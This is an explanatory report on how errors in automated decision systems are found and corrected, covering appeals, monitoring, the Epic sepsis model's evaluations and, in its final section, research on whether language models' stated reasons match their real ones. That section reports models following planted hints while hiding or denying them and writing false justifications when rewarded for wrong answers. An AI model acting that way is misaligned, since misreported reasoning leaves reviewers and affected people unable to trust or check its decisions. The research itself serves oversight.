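# Detecting and correcting flawed reasoning in deployed AI decision systems

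## How automated decisions go wrong and how errors come to light

Banks, hospitals, employers, government agencies and online platforms use software to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, invite someone to an interview or keep an account open. A decision system is rule-based or learned software that makes such a decision or produces a score or recommendation that someone else uses to make it. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules, for example "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of income". In a learned system, a training program derives patterns from past cases, and often nobody can state them in a sentence. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

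The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, covers both types, from fixed rules to generative AI. It excludes software that only performs a calculation or applies a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software does not replace anyone's judgement. However, a calculation can still be wrong, and the error then affects everyone it is applied to.

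### From output to decision

Sometimes the software makes the decision itself, such as refusing a claim or closing an account, and no member of staff looks at the case first. More often the system gives an officer a score, a summary or a proposed answer, and the officer decides. The Canadian guide calls this partial automation and applies the same directive to it as to full automation. A system can also select people for investigation, for example by estimating the probability of fraud or by matching faces at a border. Nobody has yet ruled on the flagged person's case, but they now face questions that others do not, and the Canadian guide counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision.

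Who can catch a mistake differs between these arrangements. With full automation, no staff member can catch an error before it reaches the affected person. When the system makes a recommendation to an officer, the affected person has to separate the system's score from the officer's use of it, since the officer may have corrected a bad score or misused a good one. When the system selects people for investigation, staff examine those it flagged and may never look at the rest, so people it wrongly missed can go unnoticed for a long time.

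### Wrong outcomes and flawed reasoning

A decision can turn out badly despite sound reasoning or well despite flawed reasoning. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize this distinction in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would in fact repay and 0 if not. Given the bank's aim, what they call the *normatively correct* decision is to lend when $y = 1$.

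The bank cannot see $y$ in advance. It can only know certain facts $x$ about the applicant, such as salary and existing debts. People with those facts have some true probability $p(x)$ of repaying. The bank chooses a threshold $\tau$, which sets how much risk it will take. The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if $p(x) > \tau$, but the bank actually lends if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is its model's estimate of the probability and $\tilde{x}$ is the information in its files about the applicant, which may be inaccurate.

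Suppose a bank uses a repayment probability of 0.9 as its threshold for lending, and a hundred applicants each have a true probability of 0.95. A sound system lends to all of them, and about five default, perhaps because they lose their jobs. Those five loans turn out badly even though the reasoning behind them was sound. Now suppose another applicant also has a true probability of 0.95, but his file still shows a debt that he paid off last year, so the model returns 0.7 and the bank refuses him. Two months later his employer goes bankrupt and he could not have repaid the loan, so the refusal was right only by luck.

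Flawed reasoning means a wrong rule, input, inference or goal behind a decision, whether or not the outcome is wrong. A refusal based on an old debt may turn out to be right by luck, but the debt is still in the file and could distort the decision on the next application. An operator who only compared decisions with outcomes would count the refusal as a success.

### Four places where a flaw can lie

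An automated decision can be wrong because the rule behind it is wrong. For example, a housing benefit program might convert weekly rent to monthly rent by multiplying by four. A tenant who pays £150 a week pays an average of £650 a month over a 52-week year, but the program records £600. Every tenant on a weekly rent loses out, even though the program runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

An automated decision can be wrong because the input data is wrong, even if the rule is sound. For example, a council's database might merge the records of two women with the same name and date of birth, so that one loses a childcare subsidy because of the other's salary. Errors like this tend to affect one person at a time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio comes out too high, possibly because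 of a clerical error or outdated figures. They argue that the bank should show applicants the record it holds and ask whether it is correct, which would take little effort.

An inference is a step from the facts to a conclusion that the facts alone do not settle. For example, an employer trains a model on ten years of staff records, and the model gives low scores to applicants who live far from the office because employees who lived far away used to quit sooner. After the firm moves to home working, the addresses are still accurate and the firm still reasonably wants people who will stay, but an applicant's distance from the office no longer supports the conclusion that they will quit sooner. This is an example of drift, a change in the population or the data that makes a system less accurate than it was when its developers tested it.

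Some inferences are harder to classify. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain less iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Whether the prediction is flawed, or a sound model was simply wrong in this case, depends on what the system should have taken into account. The prediction was reasonable based on diet alone, but not once the diagnosis is considered. Freiesleben and colleagues address this by defining epistemic correctness relative to a chosen set of facts and treating strong evidence from outside that set as a separate ground for overturning the decision.

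Finally, developers can aim a system at the wrong goal. For example, a job centre that wants to help people into work might have its developers train a model to predict who will leave the unemployment register within three months, because departures are easy to count. People who give up looking also leave the register, so the model may predict departures very accurately and still steer help away from those who need it. Huang and Grote cite a real case in which developers made the same mistake by using health costs as a stand-in for health need. This is probably the hardest of the four flaws to catch by measurement, because the operator measures success with the same stand-in.

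In the notation of the loan example, a data error is a difference between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$, and a bad inference is a difference between $\hat{p}$ and $p$. The bank chooses what to count as $y$ and where to set $\tau$. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes over those choices, though an affected person may want to contest them.

### Who notices an error

Monitoring means the checks an operator makes on a system after release, without waiting for complaints. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a study of the obstacles to monitoring, based on three workshops and 87 papers and aimed mainly at generative AI. One obstacle is that the true answers needed to check a system often arrive late, cost too much to collect or never arrive. In lending, for example, a bank sees whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid,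 so it has the least evidence about its refusals, which are the decisions that hurt people. Workshop participants also raised the more basic question of who should monitor systems and who should fix the problems found, but left it open.

An operator can look for errors without waiting for outcomes by having someone reread case files. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends such review for agencies that decide individual cases. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) lists several ways to choose the files. Reviewing every case suits only small caseloads. With random sampling, reviewers spend much of their time on cases with no errors, but the sample has a large advantage over complaints because it includes people who never complained. Samples weighted towards known trouble spots save time but can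 miss problems nobody has thought of.

Staff who work with the system may also notice that an output makes no sense and override it, which means replacing it before the decision takes effect. To do this, they must be willing to disagree with the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes people less willing to do so.

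The person affected by a decision usually knows the facts of the case better than anyone else involved but understands the system least. An appeal is a request, made by that person or on their behalf, for someone inside or outside the organisation to review the decision. Contestation is the broader term for challenging a decision as incorrect. It does not include changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, as when a refused borrower pays off a credit card and reapplies.

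Huang and Grote point out that developers and operators have to show that a model is reliable overall, while a person contesting a decision has to find the error in that one decision. They therefore argue that the person should only need enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, which would trigger a review to determine whether the decision should be overturned. The affected person may be unable to get even that much evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes why a decision was made from whether it was correct, and notes that most transparency rules address only the first question. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has some explanation of the decision but no way to check the score.

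Many people never appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, the draft background report for the ACUS recommendation, observe that the decision to appeal depends on things unrelated to the quality of the original decision. For instance, detention affects how likely an immigrant is to appeal, however flawed the judge's order. ACUS therefore warns agencies not to judge quality from appeal results alone. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that about one in 2,000 faulty decisions reached an outside tribunal under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised 794,000 unfounded welfare debts.

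Courts, regulators and auditors are the last to examine errors and have the strongest tools. They can demand documents and compare thousands of decisions at once, which reveals patterns that no single applicant could see. The US employment regulator compared the outputs of one company's hiring software to show that it filtered out older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or settled in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. This gap does not show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart says selection effects almost certainly explain it, only 11 cases were in the group without evidence, and one researcher coded all the cases.

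### Reversal and system correction

There are two ways to repair an error once it is found. Reversal means undoing one decision and its effects, for example by paying a benefit or reopening an account. System correction means changing the rule, model or data to prevent the same error, and reopening the past decisions it affected.

The tenant whose rent the program multiplied by four appeals, an officer works out the correct figure of £650, and the council pays her the difference. This completes the reversal in her case, but next month the program multiplies by four again for every other tenant on a weekly rent, and quite possibly for her. System correction would mean both changing the formula and recalculating the earlier awards.

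An ordinary appeal over the tenant's cheque doesn't prompt anyone to check the formula behind it. The appeal officer decides one file and may never learn that software produced the figure, let alone how. The claimant and the caseworker get the result, but the people who maintain the program don't hear about it unless someone has the job of telling them. Agencies can also have a financial reason to leave the formula uncorrected, because paying the few who appeal costs less than repaying everyone. Carney notes that officials and ministers have an interest in keeping the savings that often motivated the automation.

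Ho and colleagues argue that in American administrative law, individual rights such as appeal can correct single cases without making the whole system accurate. Quality assurance, as ACUS describes it, addresses the accuracy of the whole system by having reviewers look for recurring problems and report them to the people who write the rules and run the software.

Under a 2024 law, the leaders of Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can refer a systemic problem to the responsible department or minister, or to an advisory council. The department then has three months to report what it has done. Carney considers this a considerable improvement on the old tribunal, but finds no guarantee that departments will meet the deadline or fix the problem. Even a successful challenge may leave the error in place, since Stewart's list of ways that challenges fail includes a bureau admitting an error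 but never updating the record.

### Three rates

The error rate is the share of decisions of a given kind that are wrong. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change in the affected person's favour. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 200 people appeal and 120 win, the error rate among refusals is 10 per cent, the appeal rate is 2 per cent and the overturn rate is 60 per cent.

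The appeal rate depends on whether people know they can appeal and think it worth the effort, and the overturn rate covers only the decisions they appeal, so neither measures the share of all decisions that are wrong. Measuring that share, the error rate, requires checking decisions that nobody appealed, and it does not show whether the people harmed by the errors received a remedy.

### The nine cases

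The nine cases below appear roughly in the order in which checks could catch an error. The case on hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is about how well monitoring works after release. The case on language models that explain their decisions is about whether an operator can find a flaw by reading the stated reasons. Experiments on human reviewers measure how often staff catch a system's mistakes, and Australia's aged care assessment tool shows what happens when assessors are not allowed to override it.

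Credit scoring in Europe is a test case for the right to an explanation and to contest a decision. Coverage denials in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, are a test case for appeals. Few people appeal, so it is unclear how many of the unappealed denials are wrong. Social media moderation in Europe is a test case for handling complaints on a very large scale, and an Uber Eats account in Australia is one for reversing an automated closure. Robodebt is a test case for system correction, because officials cancelled debts one by one while they kept using income averaging, the method behind those debts.

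## Hospital sepsis alerts: monitoring a model after release

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes, so staff can easily miss them. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to flag patients before the illness becomes obvious.

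### What the model predicts, and from what

The Epic Sepsis Model is a learned system that takes data from a patient's electronic record about every 15 minutes and returns a score from 0 to 100, where higher means a greater risk of sepsis. The score is not a probability, so 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do.

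Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the data. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The inputs included antibiotic orders, which later caused problems.

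### The Michigan validation of 2021

Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against patient records from the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

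The study's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model got 0.63, well below the figures Epic had reported.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). It correctly flagged the other 843, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors were already doing, since only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

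Epic objected to Michigan's threshold of 6. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses to reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also raise the share of cases missed above 67 per cent, and 6 was already within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. The two sides also counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful.

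### Version 2 and its evaluations

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, procedures and medication given. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if staff suspected an infection and a standard score of organ function worsened by at least two points around the same time. A suspected infection shows in the record as a body fluid culture and antibiotics ordered close together.

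An early independent test came from Currey and Tarabichi in 2025. Dutta and colleagues report that it covered the emergency department of one safety-net hospital, where version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1.

Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led a larger evaluation that followed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. To compare the sites, Wong's team set each threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, about twice the share for version 1.

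The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied its threshold from another could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected. The Michigan evaluation also excluded 30 per cent of the patients with sepsis because they met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on the score in that situation.

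Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, on 198,494 encounters in 2024. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis in common use:

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

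A monitoring team that changed definitions halfway through the year would see a jump in accuracy that had nothing to do with the model.

How analysts count predictions matters even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston that used version 2 without local retraining, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they evaluated the model by stay, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts per true alert. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true alert, when they evaluated each prediction on whether it was right about the next eight hours.

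Tuttle and colleagues think the usual method overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alert. The method also leaves out false alerts for patients who developed sepsis days later. The by-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward sees. Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

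### When the alert changes the outcome

All of these evaluations compare scores with outcomes, but once a model is in use, its scores can affect the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent ten cases. The records show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so an analyst concludes that 20 per cent of the alerts were right, when the true figure was 30. The next year, staff respond faster to the same number of alerts and prevent 15 of 30 cases. The model looks worse, although nobody has changed it and the patients are better off.

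Looking only at untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but it can produce false alarms about the model (Feng, 2022). Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their outcomes provide little evidence of how the model performs on the patients it flags. Which patients go untreated also changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less, and an analyst can mistake that for a change in accuracy. Feng finds that valid monitoring is still possible, but it requires extra assumptions and comparisons between similar patients.

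With sepsis, the bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts as sepsis partly because a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ function is worsening for some other reason, the record will show a sepsis case and the alert will look correct. Automation bias would make this more common. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that such an effect may have inflated their accuracy figures. They found no significant rise in sepsis rates after version 2 went live, which is some reassurance, but their sites had already been using version 1 alerts, so the earlier rates were also subject to the effect.

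Retraining a sepsis model on recent records can make it worse. If a hospital treats patients with falling blood pressure early because the old model flagged them, many may never develop sepsis. A new model trained on their records could then learn that falling blood pressure is fairly harmless. *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from Michigan Medicine, describes a Mount Sinai study that found retraining can help at first and then degrade a model in this way.

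### Inputs that contain the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics, and those orders go into the record the model uses. A high score after that point may be accurate, but the doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such scores. They computed its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores.

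| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance. Some of the fall comes from having less data early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third rows, a smaller drop than version 1's. Epic replied that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

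Version 2 holds up better on this test. Dutta and colleagues repeated it and found little or no loss of performance when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although precision improved. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly, but the lactate result suggests that the model may still depend partly on doctors' behaviour.

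### Outcomes that come late or never

Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, much sooner than a loan default, but the standard labels have a large gap. Sepsis-3 labels cover only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a case and nobody treats it, the patient is never labeled as having sepsis, and a monitoring team would count the case as a true negative.

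The labelled onset time can also be too late to test fairly whether an alert is timely. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. An alert three hours before that onset time would count as early in most evaluations, but it would come four hours after the clinicians' average recommendation.

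The problem is worse in lending, because a bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, whereas hospital staff may still discover sepsis in a patient who triggered no alert. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) deals with the general form of this problem, in which a model must predict the outcome under one particular decision, but past records contain that outcome only for people who received that decision.

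Suppose a bank's model begins to score self-employed applicants too low and refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid. The default rate among the bank's borrowers does not rise, so its monitoring detects no problem. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and see how many repay, which costs money but measures the error directly. It could also estimate the missing outcomes from similar applicants who did get loans, provided its records include everything that influenced both the decision and the repayment.

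### Four ways of checking

The easiest check is to compare this month's inputs, such as the average age of patients or the share with a missing blood count, with those from the period when developers tested the model. The operator then investigates large differences. This requires no outcome data and can catch a broken data feed within a day. However, inputs can shift without any loss of accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the Epic model ranked patients with and without Covid-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. Predictions can also become less accurate while the inputs look normal, for example if a new strain of bacteria makes the same vital signs more dangerous.

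The operator of a sepsis model can plot its error rate on a control chart every week and set a limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal rate, beyond which someone must look into the cause. With a normal error rate of 5 per cent and 400 checked cases a week, the limit is about 8.3 per cent. If the true rate rises to 7 per cent, the weekly rate will cross the limit only about one week in seven, so the problem would typically last more than a month before the chart showed it. Charts that add up small excesses from week to week show such a rise sooner. Faults in the outcome data affect all of these charts.

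Auditing randomly chosen records can avoid some of those faults, because a clinician who reads the whole file can recognise a sepsis case that nobody treated. Wong and colleagues describe physician review as the criterion standard for labelling sepsis. But review is slow, and small audits leave the error rate uncertain. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records to confirm that their database queries and sepsis labels were accurate. Even if all 35 were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 8 per cent.

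In a silent run, the model produces scores that nobody on the ward sees, so it cannot influence treatment or outcomes. Dutta et al. and Tuttle et al. both tested version 2 this way. The inputs still reflect doctors' own suspicions, however, and silent running becomes difficult once a hospital relies on the alerts. For that reason, the four health systems in the 2026 study could not run both versions silently, so version 2 drove the alerts while version 1 ran in the background. If alerts do create some of the sepsis labels, that arrangement would have favoured version 2.

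A silent run also cannot show whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that reported better outcomes with an Epic sepsis model. It compared one health system before and after it introduced alerts, and reported 44 per cent lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis. They consider the study open to serious bias. It identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

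### How many cases a check needs

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a system's error rate has risen from 5 to 7 per cent between two periods. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, the number of checked cases needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two $z$ values depend on the error rates the operator accepts. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (the significance level), $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise (the power), $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.84. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and the denominator is 0.02² = 0.0004. So $n$ is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 checked cases in each period.

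Collecting 2,200 cases per period is manageable for a large hospital system, but small groups are harder to monitor. If errors have risen only among patients with a rare blood disorder who make up 1 per cent of cases, the operator needs 2,200 of those patients per period, which takes about 220,000 decisions. A system that makes 50,000 decisions a year would need more than four years to collect enough cases for one period. The operator can check every case from the small group and only a few from the rest, which saves labour but does not increase the number of patients. A larger rise in the error rate, from 5 to 10 per cent, can be detected with about 430 cases per period, or 43,000 decisions for the 1 per cent group.

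The same formula applies to missed sepsis cases. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share of cases caught, a hospital needs about 385 sepsis cases in each period, or about 13,000 encounters if roughly 3 per cent involve sepsis. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift by computing the model's accuracy each week, with an average of about 240 sepsis cases a week, and found none over the study period. Comparing two such weeks would miss a fall from 60 to 50 per cent about four times in ten, although a lasting decline would show up over several months. Weekly testing at the 5 per cent level would also produce two or three false alarms a year for an unchanged model.

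### Monitoring in practice

Most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after release.

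Outside medicine the evidence is mostly testimony. The NIST study of monitoring, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, started from 23 papers, from which the team drafted a set of categories with some help from language models. In April and May 2025 they held workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of an AI consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and passages from what had become 87 papers. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

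- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service and its infrastructure run consistently
- human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether it is transparent to them
- security: whether it is open to attack or misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

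Checking a sepsis model's accuracy falls under functionality, while checking whether nurses start to ignore its alerts falls under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting the category. They also list a shortage of research on feedback between people and AI systems as one of the gaps.

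Participants said that they lacked trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools, and often did not know what to measure. They had no agreed way to set a baseline or to decide how large a departure from it should trigger action. Companies that build systems and those that use them rarely share information about incidents with each other. Participants frequently complained about cost and the shortage of qualified staff, and competitive pressure pushes companies to release first and monitor later. The study does not measure how common any of these problems are. The workshop quotations come from notes, and the participants were already interested in monitoring.

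One participant said it was unclear what to do when monitoring turns up an anomaly. A bad result does not necessarily lead hospitals to stop using a model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation and almost three after the release of version 2, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

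## Language models that explain their decisions: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A sepsis score of 60 comes with no reasons, so a nurse who doubts it can only re-examine the patient. A large language model, a system trained to predict the next piece of a text, will produce reasons on request. Suppose an employer uses one to screen job applications, and it returns "Reject. The applicant has never managed staff." A recruiter who sees on the CV that the applicant ran a restaurant kitchen for six years can catch the mistake in a minute, without outcome data or statistics. An insurer could check refused claims the same way.

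Reading the explanation is a check on the system's reasoning only if management experience contributed to the rejection. A language model can write a sensible sentence about management experience whether or not it did.

### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding a likely next token based on all the text before it, which includes the instructions, the application and whatever it has written so far. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to write out its reasoning step by step in ordinary language before answering. Newer "reasoning models" do this unprompted because developers trained them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and whatever led to high-scoring answers is strengthened. These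 models typically produce a long working text, called the thinking text, and then a short answer with a few lines of justification.

If a model screening CVs writes "Reject" before its reason, the reason cannot have contributed to the rejection. If the reasoning comes first, it can contribute, because the model computes its answer from text that includes it. But that text also includes the CV, so a name or postcode can affect the decision directly, without passing through the written steps. It can also bias the steps, so that the model spends a paragraph on one applicant's employment gap and half a sentence on another's. In that case the reasoning does lead to the decision, but it doesn't mention the name or postcode that biased it.

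Ordinary training does little to make a model's stated reasons match its real ones. Models learn what explanations look like from human writing, where people tend to cite acceptable reasons, and reinforcement learning usually scores the final answer rather than the explanation. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, call reasoning unfaithful when it leaves out steps that were instrumental to the answer. Reasoning can be faithful by this definition and still be flawed, since "Rejected because she is over 50" may be a faithful account of an illegal decision.

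In an early test of faithfulness, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, they took the reasoning to be after the fact. But a capable model may not need the steps for an easy question, so the test partly measures how easy the question is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the reasoning and examines the effects downstream. It finds that the causal role of the written steps depends on the difficulty of the task. Sorting CVs is probably easy in this sense, since a current model could likely do it without written steps, so any steps it does write may well have no effect on the decision.

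### Planting a cue

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's ordinary answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A when the cue is present, the cue is very likely the reason, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

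*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman in 2023, introduced a method for testing whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones. They added cues that could sway a model's answer and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. In one experiment, the correct option in every worked example was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, and their arguments for A never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, they wrote short stories about two people with weak evidence against each, then swapped the evidence. The models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, citing whichever evidence now supported that choice. Those models are long obsolete, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) still treats the work as the foundational demonstration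 of the problem. It also describes later reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while giving the answer it pointed to.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the exercise on reasoning models in April 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its hints included a user's opinion and an answer left in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In many settings the rate was below 20 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

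### Results from 2026

The newer results are better, provided the reviewer can see the thinking text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 10,506 answers that a misleading hint influenced.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.3% |
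| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in 67 per cent of these cases, compared with 12 per cent for someone who read the thinking text. (The 2025 figures used other models and other hints, so the difference between 75 and 12 per cent is not a trend.) Recruiters and claims officers are likely to see only the answers, because many products hide the thinking text or show a summary of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it. The law sometimes requires that rejected applicants receive the justification, which is the least informative version of the reasoning.

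*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gives another reason for optimism. It uses cues that models have to work out, such as arithmetic whose result gives the answer, and the models could follow some of these cues only by writing out the steps. Across eleven models, those not told to conceal the cue tended to write it out even when they could have followed it without written steps. The paper speculates that training has entrenched this habit.

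Counting mentions is a rather loose test, though. A model can note in passing that the user suggested X, then argue for X as if the suggestion had played no part. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) therefore counts only reasoning that records a decision to act on the cue. Let $F$ be the share of cued answers that follow the cue, and $V$ the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. The share of all cued answers that follow the cue silently is then

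$$U = F \times (1 - V)$$

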